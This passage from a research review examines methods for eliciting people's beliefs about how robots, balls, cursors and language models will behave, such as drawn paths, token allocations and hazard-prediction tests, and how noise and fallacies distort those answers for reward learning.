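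Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, conclude that animation leads to accurate judgements only when a single kind of information matters. To judge a falling ball, people need only follow its centre. A spinning object is harder because its shape matters as well. In one experiment that Proffitt and Kaiser describe, people watched a spinning satellite open its solar panels, which should slow it down, just as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out their arms. People rejected animations in which the satellite stopped dead or reversed, but found it just as natural for it to speed up or keep spinning at the same rate as to slow down correctly. Their choices therefore reveal very little about what they expected the satellite to do.

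Offering still pictures as answer options can also make people's answers worse. Jennings and Davies showed 23 students a real spiral tube with six possible paths drawn on paper at its mouth. These students gave fewer correct answers than students who drew the path themselves. The options included the most common mistakes from earlier studies, and most of the students picked one of two paths. People who would otherwise have drawn a straight line may choose a curve because it looks plausible in a picture.

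A list of options also limits what people can report. If we offered only the slant and the curve for the drifting robot, someone who expected a mixture of the two would have to pick one, and we would get either a or c badly wrong. Adding a "none of these" option and letting people draw an alternative would help.

### Catching the ball

Jennings and Davies asked a third group of 22 students to catch the ball as it came out of the spiral. These students did best. The researchers take this as evidence that the part of the mind that controls movement predicts motion differently from the part that reasons about it. The pendulum experiment by Smith and colleagues showed a similar difference between catching and drawing.

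The comparison has some weaknesses. Jennings and Davies filled the groups one after another rather than assigning students at random. They also scored a catch as correct if the knuckle of the index finger came within an inch of the ball's true path, but marked a drawing wrong if it had any curve. False beliefs can show up in actions too. In another experiment by McCloskey and Kohl, people had to push a puck through a curved channel. Only a straight push would work, but 25% showed some sign of expecting the puck to curve.

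Someone can catch a ball without having predicted where it will go. Jennings and Davies describe how a baseball player can reach a high ball by running so that it seems to move steadily in a straight line. The player keeps correcting course and doesn't need to work out where the ball will land. In virtual reality, people can even catch balls whose flight breaks the laws of physics. To limit such corrections, Jennings and Davies told the students in their study to wait until the ball had passed a red mark and then reach quickly. But the ball was in view, so some students may still have reached towards where they saw it heading. Hiding the ball's flight, as Smith and colleagues did, is a safer way to make people rely on a prediction.

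Even then, people may not put a paddle where they expect the ball to go. Suppose somebody thinks the robot in the earlier example is equally likely to follow the slant or the curve, and they have to stop it at 2 metres with a barrier half a metre wide. They should centre the barrier at 0.6, where it covers both 0.4 and 0.8. A researcher who read this as a prediction would wrongly conclude that they expect a drift of 0.6, when they expect either 0.4 or 0.8. A barrier too narrow to cover both would make them choose, and so would asking them to click on the single most likely place.

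### What an aim reveals about a cursor

In cursor experiments, researchers have asked people what they intend to do and inferred from their answers what they expect to happen. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task* (Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry, 2014), 60 people slid a pen across a tablet to move a cursor to a target without seeing their hand. After they had practiced, the computer began to rotate the cursor's movement 45 degrees counterclockwise. People then had to move their hand 45 degrees clockwise of the target to make the cursor hit it, but the researchers didn't tell them this.

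Half of the participants saw a ring of numbered marks around the target. Before each reach, they named the mark they would aim for to make the cursor hit the target. Someone who aims 20 degrees clockwise of the target presumably expects the cursor to land 20 degrees counterclockwise of their aim. The marks were about 5.6 degrees apart, so each answer measures the turn they expected to within about 3 degrees.

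This reasoning works because the researchers set the goal. If a person preferred the cursor to pass just left of the target, we would mistake that preference for a belief about the rotation. The reasoning also works better late in the experiment than at the start, when people tried widely different aims, perhaps to see what would happen.

To tell whether a person expects a rotation, we need to see where they aim for more than one target. If the target is at the top of the screen, someone who thinks the computer rotates every movement counterclockwise will aim to the right of it, and so will someone who thinks the cursor always slips a few centimetres to the left. If the target is at the bottom, a counterclockwise rotation carries the cursor to the right. The person who expects a rotation will then aim left of the target, while the person who expects a slip will still aim right. Taylor and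 colleagues used eight targets in a circle, which makes this comparison possible.

The experiment also showed that people's hands did not go where they meant them to. As people practised, their movements adjusted to the rotation without their intending it. The researchers measured this by subtraction:

unintended adjustment = direction of the hand − direction of the aim.

After 320 reaches, the unintended adjustment averaged about 26 degrees for people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, and about 34 degrees for people who saw it throughout. A person with an adjustment of 26 degrees has to aim only 19 degrees clockwise to move their hand the full 45 degrees.

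This person's belief about the rotation could be described as 19 degrees or 45. They expect the cursor to turn 19 degrees from the movement they intend, and when they aim 19 degrees to one side, it does hit the target. But the cursor actually turns 45 degrees from the movement their hand makes. A system that records only the hand and assumes that people intend every movement would conclude that they expect a turn of 45 degrees. It would predict their next reach well but be wrong about what they expected.

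Taylor and colleagues checked the subtraction by switching the rotation off, hiding the cursor and telling people to aim straight at the target. In the two groups that had been naming their aims, people's hands still went about 22 and 26 degrees to one side, fairly close to the estimates. Across individuals, though, the two measures correlated only weakly (0.36). Part of the gap probably arose because the adjustment faded before and during the check.

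Asking people for their aim also changed how they reached. They took an average of 1.24 seconds to start a reach, compared with 0.59 seconds for people who didn't report an aim. In the first eight reaches after the rotation began, they corrected for it by 11 or 12 degrees, compared with 5 to 7 for the others. The ring of marks may have given them the idea of aiming somewhere other than the target. By the end, the groups did about equally well.

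Asking people where they are aiming may also reduce the unintended adjustment that the researcher wants to measure, if it encourages them to aim deliberately. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* describes deliberate aiming and unintended adjustment as competing, so people who rely heavily on aiming may adjust less. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the adjustment was somewhat smaller among people who named their aims, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

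### What happens next on the road

In the UK's hazard perception test, learner drivers watch clips from the driver's point of view and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Within a set period, earlier presses earn more points. Crundall points out in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* that the timing depends on more than what drivers expect. Two people may foresee the same thing, but one presses at once and the other waits because it doesn't seem dangerous enough to count. The timing therefore reflects their attitude to risk as well as their prediction.

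To measure prediction alone, *What happens next?* (Jackson, Chapman and Crundall, 2009) stopped each clip just before the hazard appeared. Drivers then said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. A full answer might be that a pedestrian on the left pavement is about to cross between two parked cars. Experienced drivers predicted events more accurately than novices when the screen went blank. Crundall found the same difference in three further experiments, and it was larger when the clues to the hazard were less obvious.

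Researchers in this field prefer a blank screen to a frozen picture. Crundall notes that in an earlier study, frozen clips failed to separate experienced drivers from inexperienced ones, probably because everyone had time to search the picture for clues. But a blank screen makes it harder to tell what a wrong answer means. A driver who wrongly says "nothing happens" may have a false belief about how pedestrians behave, such as that pedestrians in that position stay put, or may not have seen the pedestrian at all.

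The three questions help separate what drivers noticed from what they expected. If drivers mention the pedestrian but expect them to wait, the researcher learns something about the drivers' internal dynamics model. If they don't mention the pedestrian, the researcher can show the last frame and ask again. For reward learning, it makes sense to use both the blank screen and the frozen last frame, because the first shows what people took in while watching and the second shows what they expect once they have all the facts.

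*An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences* used an online version of the test, which asked people whether a clip contained a hazard and then offered four ways the scene might continue. Experienced drivers chose better than novices if they had spotted the hazard. Novices chose poorly whether or not they had spotted it, which suggests that noticing hazards wasn't their only difficulty. People who were better at telling hazardous clips from safe ones also made better predictions, but a general readiness to call clips hazardous made no difference, so this kind of prediction may not depend on how cautious a person is.

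According to *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, recent studies with filmed clips found that the prediction format outperforms the timed button press. Researchers in this field usually judge a test by how well it separates experienced drivers from novices, so they give credit for answers that match what really happened. A reward-learning system needs to keep the wrong answers as well, because they show what the person expected.

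The sudden cut is itself a clue, since people may guess that the clip stopped there because something was about to happen. Crundall therefore recommends mixing in clips where no hazard follows. People who are asked what happens next also name a single event without saying how likely they think it is. A driver who thinks the pedestrian has a one in five chance of stepping out may give the same answer as a driver who is certain of it.

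### Adapting the questions to a robot arm

People usually assume that a robot arm, unlike a ball, is trying to do something. Suppose an arm is reaching across a table with a cup in the middle, and an observer predicts that it will pass to the left of the cup. The observer may think the arm's joints can't bend the other way, which is part of their internal dynamics model, or that it is reaching for a plate on the left, which is a belief about the robot's policy. The prediction alone doesn't show which belief the observer holds.

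The road tests suggest that researchers could get around this by asking what the arm is reaching for before asking where it will go. They could also name the target in advance. If everyone knows the arm is going to the cup, differences in the paths they predict can't come from different guesses about the target.

When asked to draw the route they expect a robot to take, some people will probably draw the route they want it to take. On screen, the task looks almost identical to correcting the robot's route, which people did in the study by Shaheen and colleagues by dragging points along it. Asking people to click on a paused recording to show where the robot will be is harder to confuse with a correction. If the arm has just started to move, asking for one click where the gripper will be after half a second and another for after a full second also shows whether they expect it to slow down.

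Animated options are likely to work less well for a robot arm than for a ball. An arm has several joints that move together, so people have to follow more than one thing at once, and their judgements of the satellite were poor when they had to do this. They might reject an animation in which the arm stops abruptly but accept many others, including several that the motors could never produce. Asking them to click where they expect the gripper to go, and then the elbow, would probably reveal more.

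### The formats compared

The table compares the formats by what a single answer can tell a researcher.

| Format | Information gained | Effort | Known distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a path | The whole expected shape, but not the speed | One line to draw, which the researcher then has to measure | Answers can be less accurate than with moving displays, and differ between familiar and unfamiliar objects |
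| Choosing among still paths | One shape from a short list | One choice | Plausible wrong options may attract people, and other beliefs have no place on the list |
| Choosing among animated paths | Which movement looks natural, including its speed | The researcher has to make the animations and people have to watch them | Watching may correct the belief, and people accept many wrong movements of complicated objects |
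| Clicking on a point | One position, so a curved path needs at least two clicks | One click for each position | People remember an object that has vanished as being too far along |
| Catching or blocking | One position, and sometimes the timing | Special equipment or a game, and usually some practice | People may steer by sight, or cover several possible places at once |
| Naming an aim | The expected turn of a cursor, if the goal is known | About 0.65 seconds more for each reach | It leaves out unintended movement, and asking speeds up early learning |
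| Saying what happens next | One event in the person's own words, but not its probability | A short spoken or written answer, which somebody has to score | A missed clue can look like a false belief, and the cut hints that something will happen |

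## Asking what an action will cause and how likely it is

When people predict where a robot will go, they usually name one outcome without saying how sure they are. The cliff calculation needs the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a fall. An honest answer to a slightly different question can be useless for that calculation.

### Naming the situation and the action

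Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a bend beside a ditch. We ask what the robot will do, and someone says there is a 30% chance that it will skid into the ditch. As with the robot arm reaching past the cup, the answer depends on what the person believes about both the robot's policy and the dynamics. If the person thinks the robot can only skid by turning, then

P(skid) = P(the robot turns) × P(skid if it turns).

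The answer fits someone who is sure the robot will turn and thinks 30% of turns end in a skid. It also fits someone who thinks the robot will probably stop, but would certainly skid if it turned. The answer is a product of two unknowns, as it was with the risk and the loss at the cliff.

Adding "if it turns" removes the first unknown, but the answer can still mislead if the question doesn't describe the ground. For example, a person might believe that half of all bends are icy, that a turn on ice ends in a skid 60% of the time, and that a turn on dry ground never does. They might also think the robot is careful and turns at 90% of dry bends but only 10% of icy ones. Here is what this person should say to four similar questions.

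| Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is the robot to skid at the next bend? | 3% |
| When the robot turns at a bend, how often does it skid? | 6% |
| If we made the robot turn at the next bend, how likely would it be to skid? | 30% |
| If we made the robot turn at an icy bend, how likely would it be to skid? | 60% |

Only the last answer is about the dynamics alone. The second answer is low because the person takes the turn as a sign that the ground is dry. Manski worried that students who imagine choosing college might make the same kind of inference. Saying that somebody else makes the robot turn prevents this inference, and mentioning the ice makes clear which state we mean.

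In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) used wording that a robot study could copy. People watched a short animation of a cannonball flying towards a falling sphere. In one question, they had to suppose that the cannonball hits the sphere and then judge how likely the sphere was to land on the grass. In another, they had to imagine that the cannonball wasn't in the scene.

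The question should define the outcome just as carefully. Bass and colleagues point out that when researchers ask whether a tower of blocks will fall, it isn't clear what people take "fall" to mean. One person may count a single dropped block and another only a complete collapse. The question should also cover only what happens before the robot's next decision. The answer to "If it turns here, will it get home?" depends on everything the robot does after the turn, so it depends on the robot's policy as well as the effect of turning.

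### Why a rating can't go into the cliff calculation

Gong and Zhang measured beliefs with ratings from 1 to 5, as did Shaheen and colleagues. Suppose the person at the cliff, who switches to the detour at 12 steps, rates the risk of a fall as 2. To find the loss, we divide 12 by the probability of a fall, so we need a rule that converts a rating of 2 into a probability.

The loss we calculate from a rating of 2 depends on the probability it stands for, which we can't determine from the rating alone. If we space the five ratings evenly from 0 to 1, a 2 becomes 0.25 and the loss is 48 steps, but most people wouldn't call a one-in-four chance of losing a robot a low risk. If they use 2 for something like 1 in 20, the loss is 240 steps, and if they use it for 1 in 100, the loss is 1,200.

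We can't get the rule from the choices either, because they fix only the product of the risk and the loss. We could instead show the person a series of wheels with marked odds and ask them to rate the risk of each on the same scale. If they give a 2 to every wheel between 3% and 15%, then a 2 at the cliff puts the loss between 80 and 400 steps. Another person might use a 2 only for risks below 5%, so we would need to repeat this for each person, and it would be quicker to ask for a number in the first place.

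Words such as "unlikely" have the same problem. Ratings and words are still good for showing whether a belief went up or down after a warning, which is how Shaheen and colleagues mainly used them.

### Percentages, counts and tokens

A percentage can be used directly in the calculation if the person knows how to use the scale. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) checked this with two questions that had obvious answers, such as whether a ball would hit something it had already missed. In the first experiment, 12 of the 74 people who had passed a comprehension test gave a near-certain event less than 90% or a near-impossible one more than 10%. Anyone studying rare accidents should probably include two such questions, which take a few seconds, because a person who gives 10% to an impossible event will badly distort the estimated loss.

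Asking "on how many of 100 trips would it fall?" gets the same number in the form of a count. A third method is to give people 100 tokens to distribute over the possible outcomes. If the robot turns on ice, someone might put 70 tokens on "stays on the path", 25 on "slides onto the verge" and 5 on "ends up in the ditch". The answer covers every possible outcome of one action in one state, and the probabilities automatically add up to 100%.

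Several researchers have tested whether laypeople can use such tools. In one study co-written by Rothschild and Goldstein, 619 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past for 0.6 seconds each. They then predicted a fresh draw of 100 numbers from the same source. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Another typed answers to direct questions, such as what the 11th or 75th number would be if all 100 were sorted from smallest to largest. The researchers had chosen the numbers, so they could work out the right answers.

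| | Placing 100 balls | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of one answer (scale of 1 to 10) | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error after averaging people's answers | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Average shift when the same numbers came in a different order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

About 60% of the people who answered direct questions gave numbers that were out of order, for example by making the 26th larger than the 50th. Even without those people, the average error from direct questions was 26% larger than with the balls. So much of what looks like bad memory or biased belief can come from how the researcher asks.

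The result is weaker evidence about the cliff than it may seem. Direct questions about the 11th number in a row are hard to understand. With only two outcomes, nobody needs those questions, and placing 100 tokens is the same as saying how many trips in 100 end in a fall. Tokens are likely to help more when an action can end in several ways. People in the experiment were also reporting what they had just seen, so they did not have to work out what an action would cause.

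Newer comparisons mostly favour graphical tools as well. *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, by Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner, compared seven of them with the traditional questions. The most complicated tools were faster and more accurate than the questions. Hu (2020) used the average absolute error over four studies to compare a set of sliders with a tool for building a distribution out of tokens, and recommended the tokens.

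*Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* tested four interfaces by asking participants to reproduce a given target shape. They used either text boxes, sliders, a tool like the one on a popular forecasting website, or a new tool that let them click and drag the shape directly. Participants knew what to enter, so any difference from the target came from the tool or from carelessness. Clicking and dragging produced the closest matches, and participants also liked it best and found it easiest. A researcher could run the same check before a study of robots to measure how much noise the interface adds to the answers.

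People can use tokens without a computer or numeracy. Researchers in developing countries often have people lay out beans on a sheet of paper. *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries* (Delavande, Gine and McKenzie, 2011) reports an experiment in India that varied the number of beans, the order of the questions, and whether the researcher or the respondent set the range of possible outcomes. The answers were very similar across these versions, but using more beans, and more intervals with a range set in advance, made them more accurate.

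The number of tokens matters a great deal at the cliff. With 20 tokens, the smallest risk a person can express is 5%, and someone who puts one token on a fall may believe anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The loss is then between 160 and 480 steps. A person who believes the true figure of 1% will probably put no tokens on a fall, and we then can't calculate the loss because we would have to divide by zero. Asking about 1,000 trips, or letting people write in a number, is better for dangers this rare.

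It is better to ask people to spread their tokens over the outcomes of a single trip than over the number of falls in the next ten trips. Asking about ten trips would let people show how unsure they are, but their answers would also reflect mistakes about how repeated events are distributed. Urminsky (2014), in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, found that people's beliefs about repeated events, such as the number of heads in ten coin flips, are systematically wrong, whichever method researchers use to ask. Somebody could know that a coin is fair and still misjudge how often ten flips give exactly five heads (about 25% of the time).

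### When a person's answers contradict each other

So far we have treated each answer as a report on one internal dynamics model, T. If that is right, the answers have to obey the rules of probability, including the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Psychologists call breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy, and Ludwin-Peery and colleagues seem to have been the first to document it in judgements about physical events.

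In their first experiment, 60 people watched clips of a pink sphere dropping towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. Eight of the clips appeared twice, at separate points in the experiment. In one showing, people estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. In the other, they estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The average estimate was 37.4% for the sphere ending up on the grass and 44.7% for the joint event. On average over the eight clips, 72% of people rated the joint event as more likely.

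Ludwin-Peery et al. ran a second experiment, with 180 people, to test whether people were misreading the question. People might take "the cannonball will hit the sphere, and then..." to mean "*if* the cannonball hits the sphere", in which case a higher answer would not be illogical. They tried two other wordings, including one that said "both will happen" and put the grass first. The gap stayed at about 7 points, with no significant difference between wordings. A third experiment found gaps of 10 points for balls shot out of tubes, 4 for a ball bouncing off a board into a tube, and 5 for towers of blocks. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports more mixed results, with some new tasks producing the error and others not.

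No single T can produce such answers, because they imply a negative probability. If the sphere has a 37.4% chance of landing on the grass and a 44.7% chance of being hit and then landing there, its chance of landing there without a hit must be −7.3%.

### The reply from partial simulation

According to one popular theory, people predict physical events by running a rough mental simulation several times and counting the outcomes. Counting can't produce a conjunction fallacy, because every run in which the cannonball hits and the sphere lands on the grass is also a run in which the sphere lands on the grass. Ludwin-Peery et al. saw their results as a serious challenge to this theory.

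Bass and colleagues replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Let h be the chance of a hit, g₁ the chance of landing on the grass after a hit, g₀ the chance without one, and s the chance that the person includes the cannonball. Their model is

P(grass) = s × [h × g₁ + (1 − h) × g₀] + (1 − s) × g₀

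P(hit and grass) = h × g₁.

If h = 0.7, g₁ = 0.8 and g₀ = 0.1, the joint event has a probability of 0.56. Someone who always includes the cannonball gives the grass event a probability of 0.59, which is consistent because it is higher than 0.56. If people leave the cannonball out 13% of the time, their average answer for the grass event falls to about 0.53, and the joint event looks more likely than the grass event alone.

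To test this, Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 scenes with different starting points and flight paths, and asked for each of these probabilities separately. Across all the scenes, people rated the joint event 5.9 points lower than the grass alone, as they should. But in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The model fitted best with s at 0.87, and the gaps it predicted in each scene correlated strongly with the actual gaps (0.91).

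The model is good at predicting where the fallacy appears, but less good at predicting its size. Its typical error was 13 points, which is larger than the fallacy itself. Its equations also limit the gap to (1 − s) times the probability of the joint event. With s at 0.87 and the joint event at 44.7%, as in the original experiment, the limit is 5.8 points, but the actual gap was 7.3. Lowering s to 0.79, which is still compatible with the data, raises the limit to 9.4 points. Partial simulation could therefore account for the whole gap, but only if people thought the sphere had very little chance of reaching the grass without a hit. Bass and colleagues think other processes probably contribute.

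People also make errors that leaving out an object doesn't obviously explain. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people routinely lose track of which object is which, and often reverse the order of events when they make predictions.

### What contradictory answers mean for reward learning

If the person at the cliff gives a fall 8% and "a wheel slips and the robot falls" 12%, the estimated loss is either 150 steps or 100, depending on which answer is used. A model with a single T will give an estimate in between and treat the difference as noise. But the error is mostly in one direction, so asking more questions of both kinds won't cancel it out.

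We probably can't correct each person's answers by measuring how prone they are to the fallacy on a standard test. According to Ludwin-Peery et al., follow-up work found that people who make large errors in the classic problems about a person's character also tend to make large errors in problems about dice, but that errors in neither kind of problem predict errors in physics.

If Bass and colleagues are right, mentioning the cannonball makes people take it into account. Similarly, asking how likely a robot is to catch its wheel on a cable and tip over may make someone think about the cable for the first time. They would then report a belief that did not affect the ratings they gave five minutes earlier. To measure the belief behind those ratings, it makes sense to ask "How likely is the robot to tip over?" first and mention the cable only afterwards.

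The same reasoning counts against a popular way of making answers consistent, asking for the parts and calculating the whole. In the example above, a researcher who asks for h, g₁ and g₀ will calculate a probability of 0.59 for the grass, which is what the person would believe if they always thought of the cannonball. If they forgot about it when choosing where to stand, they acted on 0.1. The calculated figure is more consistent but may be a worse guide to their choice.

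How much this gap matters depends on the size of the risk. A change from 37.4% to 44.7% lowers the estimated loss from 32 steps to 27, which is tolerable. If the gap were still 7 points at a risk of 5%, the estimate would drop from 240 steps to 100. Average answers in these experiments all lay between 31% and 47%, so they don't show how large the gap is for rare events.

### Asking what a language model will get right

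When the system is a chatbot, the action is asking it a question, and the outcome is whether it answers correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 pairs of predictions about such outcomes. People first said how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their prediction. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the researchers didn't name the model.

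For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their prediction. For instance, seeing the model correctly answer a question about a television comedy did little to change whether they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. Given one pair that had changed a belief and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

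This makes it hard to cover people's beliefs about a chatbot with a few questions. We can infer what someone expects of a puck at many speeds from one answer about friction. But if we ask how well they expect a chatbot to handle chemistry, we can probably infer something about what they expect of it in biology and little about most other subjects. A researcher who collects ratings of a chatbot's answers should ask what people expect of it on the kind of task they are rating.

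People's generalisations were also sometimes wrong. After seeing a model work out a quantity in economics, some people became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which Llama-2 70B then got wrong. A rater with that belief might not check the arithmetic and so rate a wrong answer highly. Dandekar and colleagues' labellers are in a similar position, because they misjudge what the trained agent can do.

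Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well they matched people's expectations. If b is the probability that people give to the model being right, the model scores b when it is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong, and the researchers rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A large α suits users who rely on the model only when they are almost certain it is right. GPT-4 scored highest for users who need to be 50% sure (0.569, against 0.466 for the lowest model) but lowest for users who need to be 99% sure (0.379, against 0.392 for the highest).

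Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because they make people overconfident. The evidence for this is weak, since the eight models are only 0.013 apart at the 99% level and BERT estimated the beliefs used in this comparison. The models are also several generations old. People's expectations have probably changed along with the models, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such predictions repeatedly. No one in the study decided whether to use a model, so the study doesn't show that people act on the probabilities they state.

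### Predicting and planning in the same small worlds

To find out whether people act on their predictions, it would help to have them predict and plan in the same environment. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built most of what such a study needs. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like growing plants. Participants first explore a world for as long as they like, with no goal and no score. They then do one of three tasks:

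- **Prediction.** They watch a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, and choose which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- **Change detection.** They use the world again until one of its rules changes, and have to say when that happened.
- **Planning.** They get a target arrangement and have to reach it.

The plans are informative about beliefs because the researchers set the target, as they did in Rafferty's spaceship task. Mistakes in the change-detection task could be informative too. If somebody reports a change before one has happened, they have just seen something they didn't expect, which shows where their internal dynamics model was wrong. Such an answer scores no points on the benchmark, but a reward-learning system should keep it.

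Warrier and colleagues also describe questions about a whole environment, such as whether one state is reachable from another. The question "Could the robot get from here to its charger at all?" is a useful prediction question because it covers a long chain of moves and doesn't depend on what the person thinks the robot is trying to do.

The 517 participants each did five problems of the same type, so the results can't show whether people who predict a world wrongly also plan wrongly in it. They also show little about how accurate a typical person's beliefs are, because the near-perfect human scores the researchers report are based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem. A prediction problem gets full marks if at least five of the 20 people chose the right picture, which would happen on about 23% of the problems if everyone guessed at random.

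A small change to the design would make it a test of whether predictions match plans. Each person would explore a world and then do both tasks in it, with half the people predicting first and half planning first. The prediction task would ask about the moves that matter for the plan, and people would distribute tokens over the six pictures instead of choosing one. Using tokens matters most in the 17 worlds where the same action can have different results, because a single choice doesn't show whether the person thinks that result is certain or only slightly more likely than the others.

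## Separating mistaken beliefs from noisy answers

Suppose the true chance of a fall at the cliff is 1 in 100 and a person says 20 in 100. A reward-learning system should keep that error if the person also acts on it, and remove it if they don't. We can't tell from one answer whether they act on it, because people can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Source of the wrong answer | Example at the cliff | If we ask again | What the system should do |
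|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in the belief | The person thinks the wheels grip much worse than they do | They give about the same answer | Keep the error, because it also affects their choices |
| Uncertainty within the belief | The person thinks the risk could be 0.1 or 0.3 | The answer may move between the two | Use the average, and record the spread |
| Misperception of the starting scene | The person thinks the robot is closer to the edge than it is | A clearer picture changes the answer | Keep the error only if they also misjudged the scene when choosing |
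| A slip in giving the answer | The person means 20 and types 2 | The error usually goes away | Remove it |

Uncertainty alone needn't distort a choice. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should treat the next trip as having a 0.2 risk, because the expected loss depends only on the average.

People who misread a scene can seem to have mistaken beliefs about physics. In the second pendulum experiment by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, one drawing showed the cord breaking at the top of the swing. Of 34 people who saw a still picture, 8 correctly drew the ball dropping straight down, but only 2 of 33 did so after watching the pendulum swing. Many in the second group seem to have thought that the ball was still moving when the cord broke, in which case a sideways path would have been reasonable.

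### Following a ball that nobody can see

Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, tried to measure how much of people's error came from the starting scene and how much from their idea of how things move. They had 52 students play a game like Pong, in which a ball crosses the screen and the player moves a paddle up and down to catch it. After two-thirds of a second, a grey rectangle hid the ball. The ball then travelled another 600, 800 or 1,000 pixels and bounced off the walls up to twice before it reached the paddle.

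Students caught 44% of the balls, compared with the 11% expected by chance. They caught 69% on the shortest paths without a bounce and 32% on the longest paths with two bounces.

Smith and Vul then simulated each of the 648 paths 500 times, with four sources of noise:

- an error in where the ball was when it disappeared
- an error in the direction it was heading
- a small random change of direction every thousandth of a second
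- a random error in the angle of each bounce

The first two are misperceptions of the starting scene. The other two belong to the person's internal dynamics model, which in this account produces a spread of possible movements even when the start is known perfectly. Smith and Vul fitted the amounts of noise to three-quarters of the paths and tested the result on the rest. In the table, a higher score means a better prediction of where people put the paddle.

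| Model | Score on the remaining paths |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of noise | 2,588 |
| Noise in the movement only | 2,568 |
| Noise in the starting scene only | 2,197 |
| The right answer, plus typical errors for that distance and number of bounces | 2,326 |
| Best score possible | 3,259 |

Most of the noise came from the movement. The model did about as well without the starting errors, but leaving out the movement errors made it worse than a model with no physics of its own. Without movement errors, it also could not explain why people did worse with each extra bounce. On the shortest paths, a single bounce raised the standard deviation of the paddle positions from 65 pixels to 111.

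The two kinds of noise can't be fully separated, though, because either a wrong starting direction or a wandering path can make the ball end up too high. Smith and Vul could not tell whether the model needed any error in the starting direction. The ball was also easy to see, which kept misperception small.

People also placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen. The shift was 24% of the distance to the middle on the easiest paths and 84% on the hardest. No reasonable amount of noise produced this, so Smith and Vul added an expectation that balls end up near the middle. If m is the middle, s is the average end point in the simulations, and σₘ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the expectation and the simulations, then

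predicted position = (m/σₘ² + s/σₛ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σₛ²).

When the two standard deviations are equal, the prediction is halfway between m and s. As the simulations become less certain, the prediction moves towards the middle. Random noise in a person's simulations of the physics can therefore produce a consistent error in their answers.

Researchers need to know whether this pull towards the middle is a belief or a way of coping with a hard game. Smith and Vul favour the first explanation, because players weren't just leaving the paddle where it had been and the pull did not grow with practice. If the pull is a belief, it should also affect other choices that depend on where the ball will go, and a reward-learning system should keep it.

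Each student saw each path only once, which limits what the experiment can show about any one person's beliefs. The spread of answers for a path comes from 52 different people. A single noisy model for all the students fits that spread fairly well, but some of it could come from students who each had a firm and slightly different idea of how balls bounce. Showing each student some of the paths several times would separate these differences between students from the noise in each student's answers. The model also has no term for mouse errors, so it counts any as one of the other kinds of noise.

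### Judging whether a tower will fall

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) applied a similar idea to more complicated scenes. Thirteen people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated each tower six times, from 1 to 7, on whether it would fall. The researchers compared the average ratings with the average proportion of blocks that fell when a program simulated each tower repeatedly, moving the blocks slightly and adding small pushes each time.

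The program matched people best when it moved the blocks by about 20% of the length of their shorter side and the pushes were as weak as a light tap. Its predictions then had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings, compared with 0.64 for a simulation without noise. One tower stood, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any slightly different tower would have fallen. People rated it as one of the least stable.

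Someone who wrongly predicts that a tower of blocks will fall may understand gravity perfectly well but be unable to see the blocks' positions precisely enough. A researcher who treated the mistake as a false belief about gravity would expect it to recur with every tower, but a closer look at this one might correct it.

Battaglia and colleagues could also estimate a belief separately from the noise. In another experiment, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and people could tell them apart by colour. In the best-fitting model, the heavy blocks were eight times as heavy, but a ratio of ten fitted almost as well, so there is little sign that people had the ratio wrong. The amounts of noise were harder to estimate. Moving the blocks in the model had similar effects to pushing them, so several combinations of the two fitted well, and we can't tell from these experiments how much of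 the error comes from seeing the tower imprecisely and how much from uncertainty about what might disturb it.

Battaglia and colleagues estimated from how much each person's ratings varied that people base a judgement on only about three to seven simulations. If somebody at the cliff imagined five trips, each with a 0.2 chance of a fall, and counted the falls, they would count none about 33% of the time, one about 41% and two or more about 26%. The same person could honestly answer 0, 20 or 40 in 100. People may not answer questions about percentages this way, but if they do, we can learn little from a single answer about how likely someone thinks a rare danger is.

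### Objections to noisy simulation

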